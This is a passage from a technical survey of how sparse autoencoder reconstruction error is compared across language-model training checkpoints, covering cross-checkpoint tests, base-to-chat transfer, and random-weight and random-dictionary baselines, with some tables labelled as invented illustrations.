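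Sharing latent values also makes some features harder to reconstruct. A latent's contribution at each checkpoint is its shared value times a fixed decoder vector, so its contribution must vary across tokens in the same proportions at every checkpoint where it is active. Suppose a feature has strengths of 1 and 3 on two tokens at an early checkpoint, and 2 and 2 on the same tokens at a late one. One latent cannot match all four strengths, whatever its shared values and decoder norms. Even without a sparsity penalty, the best fit leaves a squared error of about 5% of the strengths' sum of squares. Two latents could match all four exactly but would raise L0, whereas separate SAEs would need only one latent at each checkpoint.

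### When a separate autoencoder is the fairer test

A separate SAE for each checkpoint measures reconstruction difficulty directly, because it rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from those activations alone. Using a crosscoder instead matters most when early and late checkpoints share it, because their activations can differ greatly in scale and the late activations may reveal features that the early ones barely contain. It matters less for neighbouring checkpoints late in training. In Delisle and Tan's experiment, sharing a dictionary between step 71,000 and the final checkpoint did not visibly worsen reconstruction. That crosscoder left 35.6% of variance unexplained outside the top component, compared with 36.6% for the one trained on two identical copies.

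Similar errors for a crosscoder and a separate SAE don't prove that joint training is harmless, because the help from other checkpoints may offset the cost of sharing. To separate the two, one can freeze the crosscoder's decoder for one checkpoint and train a new encoder that takes only that checkpoint's activations. Here are invented results for an early checkpoint, all at the same L0:

| Method | Unexplained share |
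|---|---|
| Crosscoder, encoder takes all checkpoints | 20% |
| Crosscoder's decoder, new encoder takes this checkpoint only | 26% |
| Separate SAE | 22% |

Without the other checkpoints' activations, the crosscoder's error is 26%, four points higher than the SAE's, so its dictionary suits this checkpoint less well. Adding those activations lowers the error by six points, to 20%, which makes the crosscoder look slightly better than the SAE. If that six-point reduction shrank to zero at later checkpoints, the crosscoder's curve would rise relative to the SAE's for a reason unrelated to reconstruction difficulty.

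## Testing a dictionary on a checkpoint it was not trained on

An SAE may reconstruct a checkpoint's activations badly because those activations are hard for any SAE of the same width and sparsity to reconstruct, or because it learned directions that suit a different checkpoint. Researchers can separate these causes by testing every SAE on every checkpoint.

### The evaluation grid

Suppose a study trains one SAE at each of three checkpoints, with the same width and L0, and tests each SAE on all three. Here are invented values for the share of variance left unexplained:

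| SAE trained at | Tested at step 512 | Tested at step 2,000 | Tested at step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 512 | 15% | 50% | 85% |
| Step 2,000 | 35% | 22% | 45% |
| Step 143,000 | 50% | 38% | 30% |

On the diagonal, the SAE and the activations come from the same checkpoint, so these cells measure reconstruction difficulty, which rises from 15% to 30%. The other cells in a column also include the error added by using an SAE trained on a different checkpoint. At step 512, the final checkpoint's SAE leaves 50% unexplained, with 15 points due to reconstruction difficulty and 35 due to the mismatch between checkpoints.

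Researchers who trained only the final SAE, as Sawmya and colleagues did for Pythia-12B, would have only the bottom row. The error in that row falls from 50% to 30%, so the activations would seem to get easier to reconstruct even though they are getting harder.

The error from mismatch also depends on the direction of the test. The step-512 SAE adds 55 points of error at step 143,000, but the final SAE adds only 35 at step 512. One would expect this if the model kept many early features and added new ones, because the late dictionary would then contain many of the features needed to reconstruct the early checkpoint's activations.

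The grid can also show that an SAE was badly trained. If an SAE from another checkpoint has a lower error than the one on the diagonal, at equal width and L0, then training the diagonal SAE on its own checkpoint failed to find a better dictionary that exists.

With twelve checkpoints, testing every dictionary on every checkpoint requires 144 tests but only twelve training runs, so it takes little more compute than testing each dictionary only on its own checkpoint. Each checkpoint's activations need the same centring and scaling before the test, or a change in their length will look like a mismatch with the dictionary. L0 also needs checking in every test unless the SAEs use TopK, because a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder may activate more latents on activations unlike those it was trained on.

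### When a change in the activations makes a dictionary outdated

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, derive the cost of mismatch for a linear autoencoder. This simpler network projects every activation onto the same $k$ directions. Let $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance matrix of the activations at time $t$, $P_t$ the projection onto the $k$ directions with the most variance, and $P_0$ the projection learned earlier. Keeping the old projection adds an error of

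$$S(t) = \mathrm{tr}\left[(P_t - P_0)\,\Sigma_t\right] \ge 0$$

In a two-dimensional example, the dictionary is a projection onto $k = 1$ dimension, and the activations have a variance of 4 along one axis and 1 along the other. The best projection keeps the first axis and leaves an error of 1. If both axes then rotate by 30°, a new projection still leaves an error of 1, but the old one leaves $1 + (4-1)\sin^2 30° = 1.75$. The extra 0.75 comes entirely from the mismatch between the old projection and the rotated activations. If the variance along the second axis instead grows to 3 without any rotation, the old and new projections both leave an error of 3. The activations are then harder to reconstruct, although the old projection is still the best one.

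An SAE is more sensitive to rotation than a linear autoencoder. A linear autoencoder only has to find the right subspace, but an SAE has to reconstruct each token's activation from a few latents, so its directions must line up with individual features. Its error can therefore rise when features rotate, even if they stay within the same subspace.

A failed test therefore doesn't show that the features themselves have changed. In *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) moved SAE weights between models of different sizes by fitting an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) between their residual streams. The same could be done between two checkpoints. If the map brought an old SAE's error close to the diagonal, most of the mismatch would come from features that changed direction but kept their relations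 to each other, as many do near step 1,000 in Pythia.

### Dictionaries for a model's output weights

In *Learning to Read Out*, Matteo He and colleagues did part of such a comparison with output weights instead of activations. These weights form the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores a possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's row with the final hidden state.

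Reconstructing these rows is a different task from reconstructing activations, so a trend in one may not appear in the other. Pythia-160M has 50,304 rows at every checkpoint, and a rare token's row counts as much as a common one's. Activations vary with context, and common tokens supply many similar examples. The difference is greatest at step 0, when activations already reflect the input token but the output rows are still random.

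He and colleagues centred and scaled the rows at each of 32 checkpoints, then trained one joint dictionary per model, a crosscoder with the same gate and sparsity penalty as Ge and colleagues' activation crosscoders. Explained variance here is an average over checkpoints, measured on the same rows used for training:

| Model | Dictionary width | Explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 24,576 | 0.920 | 286 |
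| Pythia-1B | 24,576 | 0.861 | 517 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 0.808 | 742 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32,768 | 0.853 | 558 |

For Pythia-160M, they also trained a separate SAE at every checkpoint and tested an SAE from the final checkpoint on all the earlier ones. At a width of 8,192, the dictionaries compare as follows:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, all 32 checkpoints | 0.776 on average | 204 |
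| Separate SAEs, each on its own checkpoint | 0.729 to 0.824 | 925 to 1,150 |
| Final-checkpoint SAE, on the final checkpoint | 0.793 | 1,088 |

The paper reports that the SAE trained on the final checkpoint fails on early checkpoints, but it plots the errors without stating their values. SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint all explain at least 72.9% of the variance with a similar number of active latents, so much of the final SAE's failure must come from a mismatch between its dictionary and the early checkpoints' activations.

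The joint dictionary stays within 0.1 of the separate SAEs' explained variance at every checkpoint. It activates 1.9–3.5% of its latents per row, or about 160 to 290, compared with 11–14% for the separate SAEs. The separate SAEs are a weak baseline, so this gap may overstate the advantage of joint training. They activate more latents than the model has dimensions (768), and they trained for 100 passes through the data instead of 300. A fair comparison would give both the same training and match their number of active latents (L0).

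High explained variance also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Replacing the real output weights with the 8,192-latent joint dictionary's reconstruction raised Pythia-160M's loss at the final checkpoint by 3.76. The wider dictionary for Pythia-1B raised that model's loss by only 0.23.

Pythia-1B also has a faulty checkpoint at step 116,000, where the joint dictionary's explained variance drops to 0.755. To find out why, He and colleagues combined the hidden states from step 47,000 with output weights from other checkpoints. The loss was 2.50 with the weights from step 102,000, 5.55 with those from step 116,000, and 2.95 with those from step 130,000. The step 116,000 weights caused the same spike in loss with hidden states from step 143,000. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) also lists this checkpoint as defective. Studies of Pythia-1B should leave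 it out, or they may report a late rise in difficulty unrelated to learning.

### A baseline without sparse features

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions that capture the most variance and uses all of them for every row. He and colleagues fitted it separately at each checkpoint. At the final checkpoints, 512 components explained only 26–41% of the variance. PCA would need roughly 1,360 to 1,660 components to match Pythia-1B's dictionary, which uses 517 active latents per row. It would need about 1,760 if the variance of the model's output rows were spread evenly over all 2,048 dimensions, so the actual variance is fairly close to evenly spread.

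In OLMo-2-7B, 512 components explain nearly all the variance in the output weights at steps 150 and 1,000, although the rows have 4,096 dimensions. With 1,024 components, the explained variance is above the joint dictionary's overall 85.3% up to step 3,000 and below it from step 4,000 onwards. The early output weights are therefore easy to reconstruct without sparse features, so a low SAE error on them would be weak evidence that the SAE had found meaningful features.

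PCA with a fixed number of components is a useful baseline across checkpoints. In a study of activations, it would show whether a low SAE error comes from sparse structure or just from variance concentrated in a few dimensions. PCA and a sparse dictionary don't have equal budgets, though, because the dictionary can choose different latents for each row.

### From base models to chat models

Researchers have tested transfer most often between a base model and the chat model that developers make from it by further training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, trained SAEs on both versions of several models and swapped them. For Mistral-7B, leaving out the small share of tokens with unusually large activations, they found:

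| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Explained variance | Cross-entropy increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 0.12 |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 0.28 |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 0.10 |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 0.08 |

The base and chat models are about equally hard to reconstruct with their own SAEs. Kissane and colleagues concluded that the base SAE transfers surprisingly well to the chat model, because it raises the chat model's loss by only 0.02 more than the chat SAE does. But the base SAE leaves 39% of the variance in the chat model's activations unexplained, compared with 31% for the chat SAE, even though it uses 25 more latents per token.

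Transfer failed completely on the first version of Gemma 2B, where the base SAE's squared error on the chat model was about 16 times the variance. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights.

The base SAE also failed on the tokens with unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. Including them cut its explained variance on Mistral's chat model from 60.9% to 32.2%. Training it on 5 million more tokens raised this to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of a chat SAE trained on 800 million. Most of the error therefore came from the mismatch between the SAE and the chat model, and could be corrected with little further training.

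Later work found that SAEs transfer between newer models as well. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) reports that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B raised the base model's loss by 0.863 and the chat model's by 0.886. The difference is small, but the increase was already large on the model the SAE was made for. A course project, *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, linked successful transfer to how similar the two models' activations are.

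In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from that of changing the text. They tested base SAEs with 65,536 latents and $k = 100$ on six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained share by about 5%, and switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. Most of the apparent model mismatch in such a test can therefore come from the change in text.

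Galichin and colleagues also found that the similarity between base and chat activations doesn't fully explain why the base SAE transfers. On identical text, the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9 for 13–17% of tokens. For these tokens, the base SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared distance between the two activations, so the SAE was reconstructing part of what fine-tuning had changed. They take this as evidence that chat models mostly use existing features in new ways.

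Further training of a model can still make a dictionary useless. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports that an SAE for CLIP, a model of images and text, "effectively collapses" after standard fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) nevertheless keeps its SAEs for Gemma 3 1B frozen on purpose, so that any change in the latents must come from the language model. This detects a change in the activations, but it can't show whether they have become harder to reconstruct.

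### Checkpoints that lie close together

Gupte and colleagues tested SAEs over a series of small updates, which is closer to comparing neighbouring checkpoints. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds, each on text generated by the previous round's model, with a control trained on real text. Frozen SAEs got steadily worse relative to the control, and fine-tuning them on the new activations removed most of the gap. In Gemma, the frozen SAE at layer 5 deteriorated little, while the one at layer 19 deteriorated most.

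Five rounds used about 26 million tokens, as many as twelve steps of Pythia's original training, but split into about 1,560 smaller batches. A dictionary can therefore become outdated after little additional text. But the paper reports only differences from the control, so it doesn't show how much ordinary training on real text would harm a frozen SAE.

Late in pretraining, using a dictionary on a neighbouring checkpoint probably does little harm, as the short warm starts of Xu et al. suggest. He et al. tested their joint dictionary for Pythia-160M's output weights on eight checkpoints it had not been trained on, all from step 10,000 or later. For each one, they interpolated the encoder and decoder weights between the two nearest training checkpoints. Explained variance stayed within 0.011 of its level on the training checkpoints. However, interpolating the model's output weights directly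 worked even better, so the test mainly shows that those weights change smoothly after step 10,000. It doesn't cover the early steps, where neighbouring checkpoints can differ far more.

Testing a frozen SAE can also reduce the number of new SAEs to train late in the series, because its error sets an upper limit on difficulty at a neighbouring checkpoint. Suppose an SAE trained at step 64,000 leaves 28% of the variance unexplained there and 29% at step 70,000, with the same L0. An SAE trained at step 70,000 should do at least as well, so difficulty there is at most 29%. This rules out a large rise between the two checkpoints, but detecting a fall would require training a new SAE.

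## Using an untrained model as the baseline

Every comparison of checkpoints should include step 0, when the model's weights are still random. Nothing an SAE finds in the activations at that step can come from the model's training, so the SAE's error there shows how much of a reconstruction score comes from the text and the architecture. Leaving 20% of the variance unexplained at the final checkpoint is much more impressive if the figure at step 0 is 60% than if it is also 20%.

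### Five versions of each Pythia model

Heap and colleagues compared trained and random Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the residual stream in five conditions:

| Condition | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random, matched to the trained weights |
| Fully re-randomised | random, matched to the trained embeddings | random, matched to the trained weights |
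| Step 0 | original random values | original random values |
| Noise | a new random vector at every occurrence | trained |

"Matched" means the random values come from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the trained matrix they replace. In the noise condition, a token such as "the" gets a different vector each time it occurs, so the activations contain no consistent information about the input token.

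The SAEs used TopK with $k = 32$ and had 64 latents per dimension, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. Each was trained on 100 million tokens of RedPajama, an open text collection. L0, relative width and training budget are the same in all five conditions, so the comparison is fair at one point on each sparsity–error curve.

### Similar scores with and without training

Across layers and model sizes, explained variance and cosine similarity were broadly similar in the trained, re-randomised and step-0 models. Both were often far lower in the noise condition. Error also tended to rise from layer to layer in that condition, while it fell in the other four. The paper plots these results without stating values, so step 0 and the trained model could still differ moderately. Even so, the results are evidence against the view that activations from the earliest checkpoints are hard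 to reconstruct, at least at step 0 and with dictionaries this wide.

Heap and colleagues also measured how well a language model could explain the latents. For 100 latents per SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation based on the text that activated the latent most. It then used only that explanation to judge which marked tokens in other passages activated the latent. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Latents from the trained and random models had similar scores, while those from the noise condition stayed near 0.5. Random models scored relatively low at the size of Pythia-70M, but the gap between random and trained models narrowed at larger sizes. Scores fell in deeper layers of the 70M, 160M and 410M models, but not of the 1B model.

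The pattern held with a billion training tokens in Pythia-70M and 410M, and with 16 to 128 latents per dimension in Pythia-160M. In Pythia-1B, an SAE with two latents per dimension and $k = 4$ explained clearly less variance than the standard one, but its latents got similar interpretability scores. These scores therefore can't substitute for reconstruction error.

SAEs can score similar explained variance on a trained model and a random one even when the activations aren't equally hard to reconstruct, because the dominant direction inflates the trained model's score far more. Suppose an SAE for each version of Pythia-160M reconstructs that direction perfectly and leaves 5% of the total variance unexplained. Delisle and Tan's figures for layer 6 imply that it misses 66% of the variance outside that direction in the trained model, but only 5% in the random one.

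### A latent for every token

The width of these dictionaries probably makes the random models' activations easier to reconstruct, because it leaves room for latents that each represent a single token. Pythia's vocabulary has 50,304 entries. The SAEs for Pythia-160M have 49,152 latents, almost one per token, and those for Pythia-6.9B have about five per token. An SAE could use one active latent to reconstruct the token's embedding and the other 31 for whatever the random layers add. Even the narrowest dictionary for Pythia-160M, with 12,288 latents, has room for the most common tokens, which make up most text.

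The noise condition removes this shortcut, but an SAE can explain some variance even in pure noise, because a few of its many latents will happen to point in roughly the right direction. Suppose the noise has equal variance in all $d$ dimensions and the dictionary consists of $n$ random directions. If the SAE uses the $k$ directions that match best, with the best possible values, it explains a share of roughly

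$$\frac{q}{1+q}, \qquad q = \frac{k\,s^2}{d}$$

where $s^2$ is the average square of the $k$ largest of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. With the settings for Pythia-70M, $s^2$ is about 11.4 and the SAE explains about 42% of the variance. With those for Pythia-6.9B, $s^2$ is about 15.3, but the share is only 11%, because 32 latents cover much less of a space with 4,096 dimensions than of one with 512. An explained variance of 40% could therefore come from structureless activations in a small model, but not in a large one.

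### Why step 0 differs from re-randomised weights

The re-randomised models resembled the trained model more closely than step 0 did. The difference was clearest in the L1 norm of the latent values in larger models. Heap and colleagues suggest that the size of the weights may be the reason, since training changes it and their re-randomisation keeps the trained size.

Part of this difference may be unrelated to reconstruction difficulty, because the L1 norm grows with the length of the activation vectors even if the SAE explains the same share of variance.

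The size of the weights can also change what the activations contain. Suppose a token's embedding has length 1 and each of six layers adds a vector perpendicular to everything before it. If each added vector has length 0.1, the embedding makes up 94% of the activation's squared length after six layers. If each has length 0.5, the embedding makes up 40%. An autoencoder with one latent for each token would reconstruct the first activation well and the second poorly, although the layers are random in both cases.

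A study of checkpoints can use both baselines to separate the effect of weight size from the effect of what the weights have learned. In this invented example, the SAEs have the same width and L0:

| Model | Unexplained share |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | 10% |
| Final checkpoint, fully re-randomised | 18% |
| Final checkpoint | 30% |

The 8-point rise from step 0 to the re-randomised model comes from the size of the weights, and the other 12 points from their learned arrangement. Without the re-randomised model, a researcher might attribute all 20 points to new features.

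### Do random networks preserve sparse structure or create it?

Heap and colleagues propose two explanations for why random models score well. The input may already have sparse structure that a random network preserves, or the network may create such structure itself.

Preservation is easy to show for a single matrix. Suppose an input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ has few nonzero entries, the columns of $D$ are feature directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

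$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\varepsilon$$

The output has the same sparse coefficients $z$, and its feature directions are the columns of $WD$, so an SAE can look for the same kind of code in the output as in the input. This argument is not exact when the network applies a ReLU, so Heap and colleagues tested that case with simulated data.

One experiment used inputs generated from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time, and Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. Both were passed through a random two-layer network. At equal explained variance, SAEs reconstructed the original feature data with much sparser codes than the original noise, but the codes for the network's outputs were only slightly sparser for the feature data than for the noise. The random network seems to make its output look sparse almost regardless of the input. GloVe word vectors, an older type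 of word embedding, and matching noise also became easier to reconstruct after passing through such a network.

Heap and colleagues' main plots measure sparsity as the latents' L1 norm divided by the square root of their L2 norm. As written, this measure falls whenever the latent values shrink, so a random network that only made its inputs smaller would seem to make them sparser. They also plot L0, which doesn't have this problem, but discuss only the main measure in the text.

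The simulation also differs from a transformer, where each layer adds its output to the residual stream instead of replacing it. The input's structure, or lack of it, therefore persists through the transformer's layers. This could explain why activations in the noise condition remained hard to reconstruct and got harder with depth.

Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more. A sixth condition, with random weights and a new noise vector for every token, could help decide. If SAEs reconstructed those activations well, the random layers would have to be creating the structure. If the SAEs reconstructed them poorly, the low error at step 0 would come mostly from consistent token embeddings.

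### Simpler latents at similar scores

The latents in trained and random models differ even where their scores match. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activate each latent. For the passages that activate a latent most, let $p_v$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $v$. The entropy of the latent is then

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

The entropy is zero if a single token accounts for all the activation, and grows as the activation spreads over more tokens. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise with depth.

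At step 0, before training, one latent in layer 12 of Pythia-6.9B responded to the word "trainers" and one in layer 4 to "papers". In the trained model, a latent in layer 8 responded to economic development, activating on words such as "Development" and "Authority". Another in layer 20, with an entropy of 0.64, responded to parts of surnames such as "Dunham" and "Jolie", and its explanation scored 0.90. Only trained models had latents with both high entropy and a high explanation score.

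Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction. The noise condition had consistently high entropy because its latents responded to unrelated tokens, and their explanations scored near 0.5. A study that tracks entropy across checkpoints therefore also needs an interpretability score.

### Evidence from one-layer and board-game models

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) judged a random model less favourably in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They shuffled the entries of every weight matrix in a one-layer transformer and trained an SAE on the activations of its 512 neurons. Many latents responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". The rest responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find sensible explanations for them.

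Heap and colleagues cite this experiment as a case where automated scores distinguished the two models well. But when Bricken and colleagues used a language model to predict when latents would activate, the random model had the higher median score. It had more single-token latents, which are easy to explain. Among the other latents, the trained model's scored higher, and the random model's scored about the same as individual neurons.

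Two other tests favoured the trained model. Human ratings were higher, although up to 3 of the 14 points depended on a latent's effect on predictions, which is meaningless in a shuffled model. In the other test, a language model used each explanation to predict which tokens the latent made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for the trained model and 50% for the random one, which is no better than guessing. None of these tests measures reconstruction error.

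Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, found a much larger gap between trained and random models when they studied eight-layer, 512-dimension models of chess and Othello move lists. They measured how well each piece's position could be identified from the SAE's latents, using the F1 score, which is 1 when a test finds every piece without false alarms. The best SAEs scored 0.85 for the trained chess model and 0.01 for a random one. For Othello, the scores were 0.95 and 0.08.

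The random chess model barely contains this information in an accessible form. A linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the activations, scored only 0.26 on piece positions in the random model, compared with 0.98 in the trained one. The SAE could not recover what the model had not computed. For other properties of the game, the results depended on whether the list of moves gave them away:

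| Property | Probe, trained | Probe, random | SAE, trained | SAE, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Squares under threat | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Player still has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

A random chess model can score well on a property that correlates with the number of moves played, or with a piece of notation such as the one for castling. SAEs on the random model detected a queen almost as well as SAEs on the trained model, but failed completely to detect check.

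The metric explains most of the disagreement with Heap and colleagues. A reconstruction score rises with any regularity the autoencoder captures in the activations, including token identity, while the board test measures only properties that the researchers specified. The data also matter. Heap and colleagues argue that useful chess concepts need not be rare the way most words are, so they may suit a sparse code less well. Karvonen and colleagues scored chess activations only at the full stop before White's move, so the current token was always the same and a latent for each token would have been useless.

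Model size is a weaker explanation. The board-game models are about as small as Pythia-70M, whose random versions also got relatively low interpretability scores. But the one-layer model is even smaller, and its random version had the higher median.

### Keeping the language model and randomising the dictionary

A random baseline can also replace the dictionary instead of the model's weights. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B while keeping parts of them at or near their random starting values. Each SAE had 73,728 latents and trained on 500 million tokens. For JumpReLU SAEs at L0 = 160, they found:

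| Dictionary | Explained variance | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 15% |
| Decoder directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 21% |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.60 | 40% |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.58 | 42% |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs on standard metrics. That is generous for reconstruction, since fixing the decoder nearly triples the error. In the partly frozen version, which has 21% error, each decoder vector had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Up to 36% of its squared length could still come from learned directions, so this version isn't purely random.

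Much of the 58% for a fixed decoder may reflect the size of the dictionary and the large number of active latents. By the formula for pure noise above, 160 of 73,728 random directions would explain about 40% of the variance even in activations with no structure. That figure should be higher for real activations, which concentrate their variance in fewer directions.

The dictionaries differed less on the other metrics. The partly frozen version of BatchTopK, another type of SAE, scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version. At L0 = 225, the best single latent identified a concept correctly 70% of the time, whether the decoder was trained or fixed.

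*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for trained SAEs. It compares a trained SAE with an untrained random encoder of the same width, 131,072, and about the same L0. On biomedical matching tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher on mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The random encoder did worse than the model's raw activations. Unlike the partly frozen SAEs, it had no trained weights that could compensate for its random directions.

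The fixed random decoder is a useful control at every checkpoint. If the fully trained SAE's error stays at 20% while the fixed decoder's error rises from 30% to 50%, learned directions have become more important to reconstruction, which the fully trained SAE's error alone would not show.

### Measures that separate trained from random models

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at how a layer computes its output instead of how well an SAE reconstructs it. They trained one TopK SAE on the input of an MLP, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately, and another on its output. They then measured how each active output latent changes when an active input latent changes slightly. These derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, with entries

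$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial s_{y,i}}{\partial s_{x,j}}$$

where $s_{x,j}$ is the value of an input latent and $s_{y,i}$ that of an output latent. With $k = 32$ for both SAEs, at most $32 \times 32 = 1{,}024$ entries can be nonzero for each token. If most of these are close to zero, each output latent depends on only a few input latents.

In Pythia-410M and Pythia-70M, the trained model had fewer large entries than a re-randomised one. The difference was small with ordinary SAEs, but much larger when Farnik and colleagues trained the two SAEs together and added a penalty on the size of the entries. They suggest that models acquire sparse connections between latents through training.

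The comparison counts entries above fixed thresholds, so a difference in the typical size of latent values could explain some of the gap. Expressing each entry relative to the typical values of its two latents would remove this effect. The method is fast enough to repeat at several checkpoints, since a pair of these SAEs took 72 minutes to train on Pythia-70M, compared with 33 minutes for one ordinary SAE.

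The geometry of the dictionary may also reflect training. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares SAEs for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, with SAEs trained in the same way on a copy with random weights. It measures how unevenly a dictionary's directions contribute to spanning the activation space. In all ten layers compared, the contributions were more uneven for the trained model, while the unevenness for the random copy stayed near its minimum. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

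### Reading a flat error curve

If SAE error is the same at every checkpoint from step 0 to the end of training, at several values of L0 and with the dominant direction excluded, then the activations have not become much harder or easier to reconstruct with a dictionary of that width. A low error at the end of training would then not be evidence that the SAE had found learned features, because an SAE on the untrained model does equally well.

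A flat curve would not mean that the activations still contain the same features. One way to check is to compare the SAE with a lookup table that outputs the average activation of each token and ignores context. Here are invented values for such a comparison:

| Unexplained share | Step 0 | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 25% | 65% |
| SAE | 20% | 20% |

The SAE's error is the same at step 0 and at the final checkpoint, even though training has changed what the language model's activations represent. At step 0, the SAE explains only five percentage points more variance than the lookup table. At the final checkpoint, it explains 45 points more, so it must be reconstructing a lot of information that depends on context.

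A flat curve also would not mean that the SAE finds the true features equally well throughout training. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of SAE on simulated activations with 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7–9%. The SAEs mostly missed rare features, which contribute little to the total error. An SAE could therefore miss most of the rare features that a model learns late in training without any visible rise in its error.

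Heap and colleagues tested only step 0 and the final checkpoint, so the similar errors they found don't show that the error stays constant in between. Reconstruction could get harder while Pythia's loss falls steeply between steps 512 and 2,000, then get easier again, and their comparison would not detect it.

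## Counting features and finding the dictionary size a checkpoint needs

Because reconstruction error can hide rare features, researchers may want to count a model's features directly. The number of live latents, those that activate at least once on a large sample of text, is the easiest count to report, but it depends on the SAE as much as on the language model. The dictionary width needed to reach a chosen error is a more useful measure.

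### What the count of live latents depends on

Dictionary width has the most obvious effect. *ELROND* (2026) reports SAEs of six widths trained on the same 50,000 vectors, all with $k = 32$. Four of them had these numbers of live latents:

| Dictionary width | Live latents | Share of dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% |

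The vectors are gradients from an image generator, so the exact numbers don't apply to language models. But every row uses the same data, and the count still grows sixfold without levelling off.

The number of dead latents also depends on the training method. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions. Only 7% died in their dictionary of 16 million when they started the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Keeping latents alive doesn't guarantee they are useful, though. In tests on simulated data with known features, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports a method that left only two latents dead but recovered the features less accurately than another method.

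The definition of "dead" also varies. Gao and colleagues call a latent dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens. *Learning to Read Out* uses a firing rate of at most one in a million. Pythia-160M has about 1.6 million pairs of output row and checkpoint, so a latent that activates on only one of them counts as dead.

Several live latents can also share one feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives an example from a model that turns whole texts into vectors. In an SAE with 512 latents, one latent detected the prefix "a", including 96% of cases with "ab", 88% with "ap" and 99% with "as". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent detected only 24%, 34% and 39% of these cases, and three new latents specialised in "ab", "ap" and "as", a pattern called feature splitting. A general latent for "a" returned in still wider SAEs. The splitting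 disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the narrower SAEs as many active latents as the widest ones, so the number of latents per feature depends on L0 as well as width.

A feature with more than one dimension can take up even more latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle. The loss kept falling slightly as dozens of latents divided the circle into shorter and shorter arcs. In a simulation with one such feature among many simple ones, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. This may be rare in practice, because the SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension when the points also varied in their distance from the centre, which Michaud and colleagues consider more realistic.

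### Weighting latents by how much they are used

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, replace the count of live latents with a count of "effective features". If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total activation over a sample, the effective number is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

A thousand latents with equal shares give $F = 1{,}000$. If ten of them split half the total equally and the other 990 split the rest equally, $F$ is about 199. For an SAE on the second MLP layer of Pythia-70M (labelled MLP 1), 21,000 latents activated but $F$ was 5,600.

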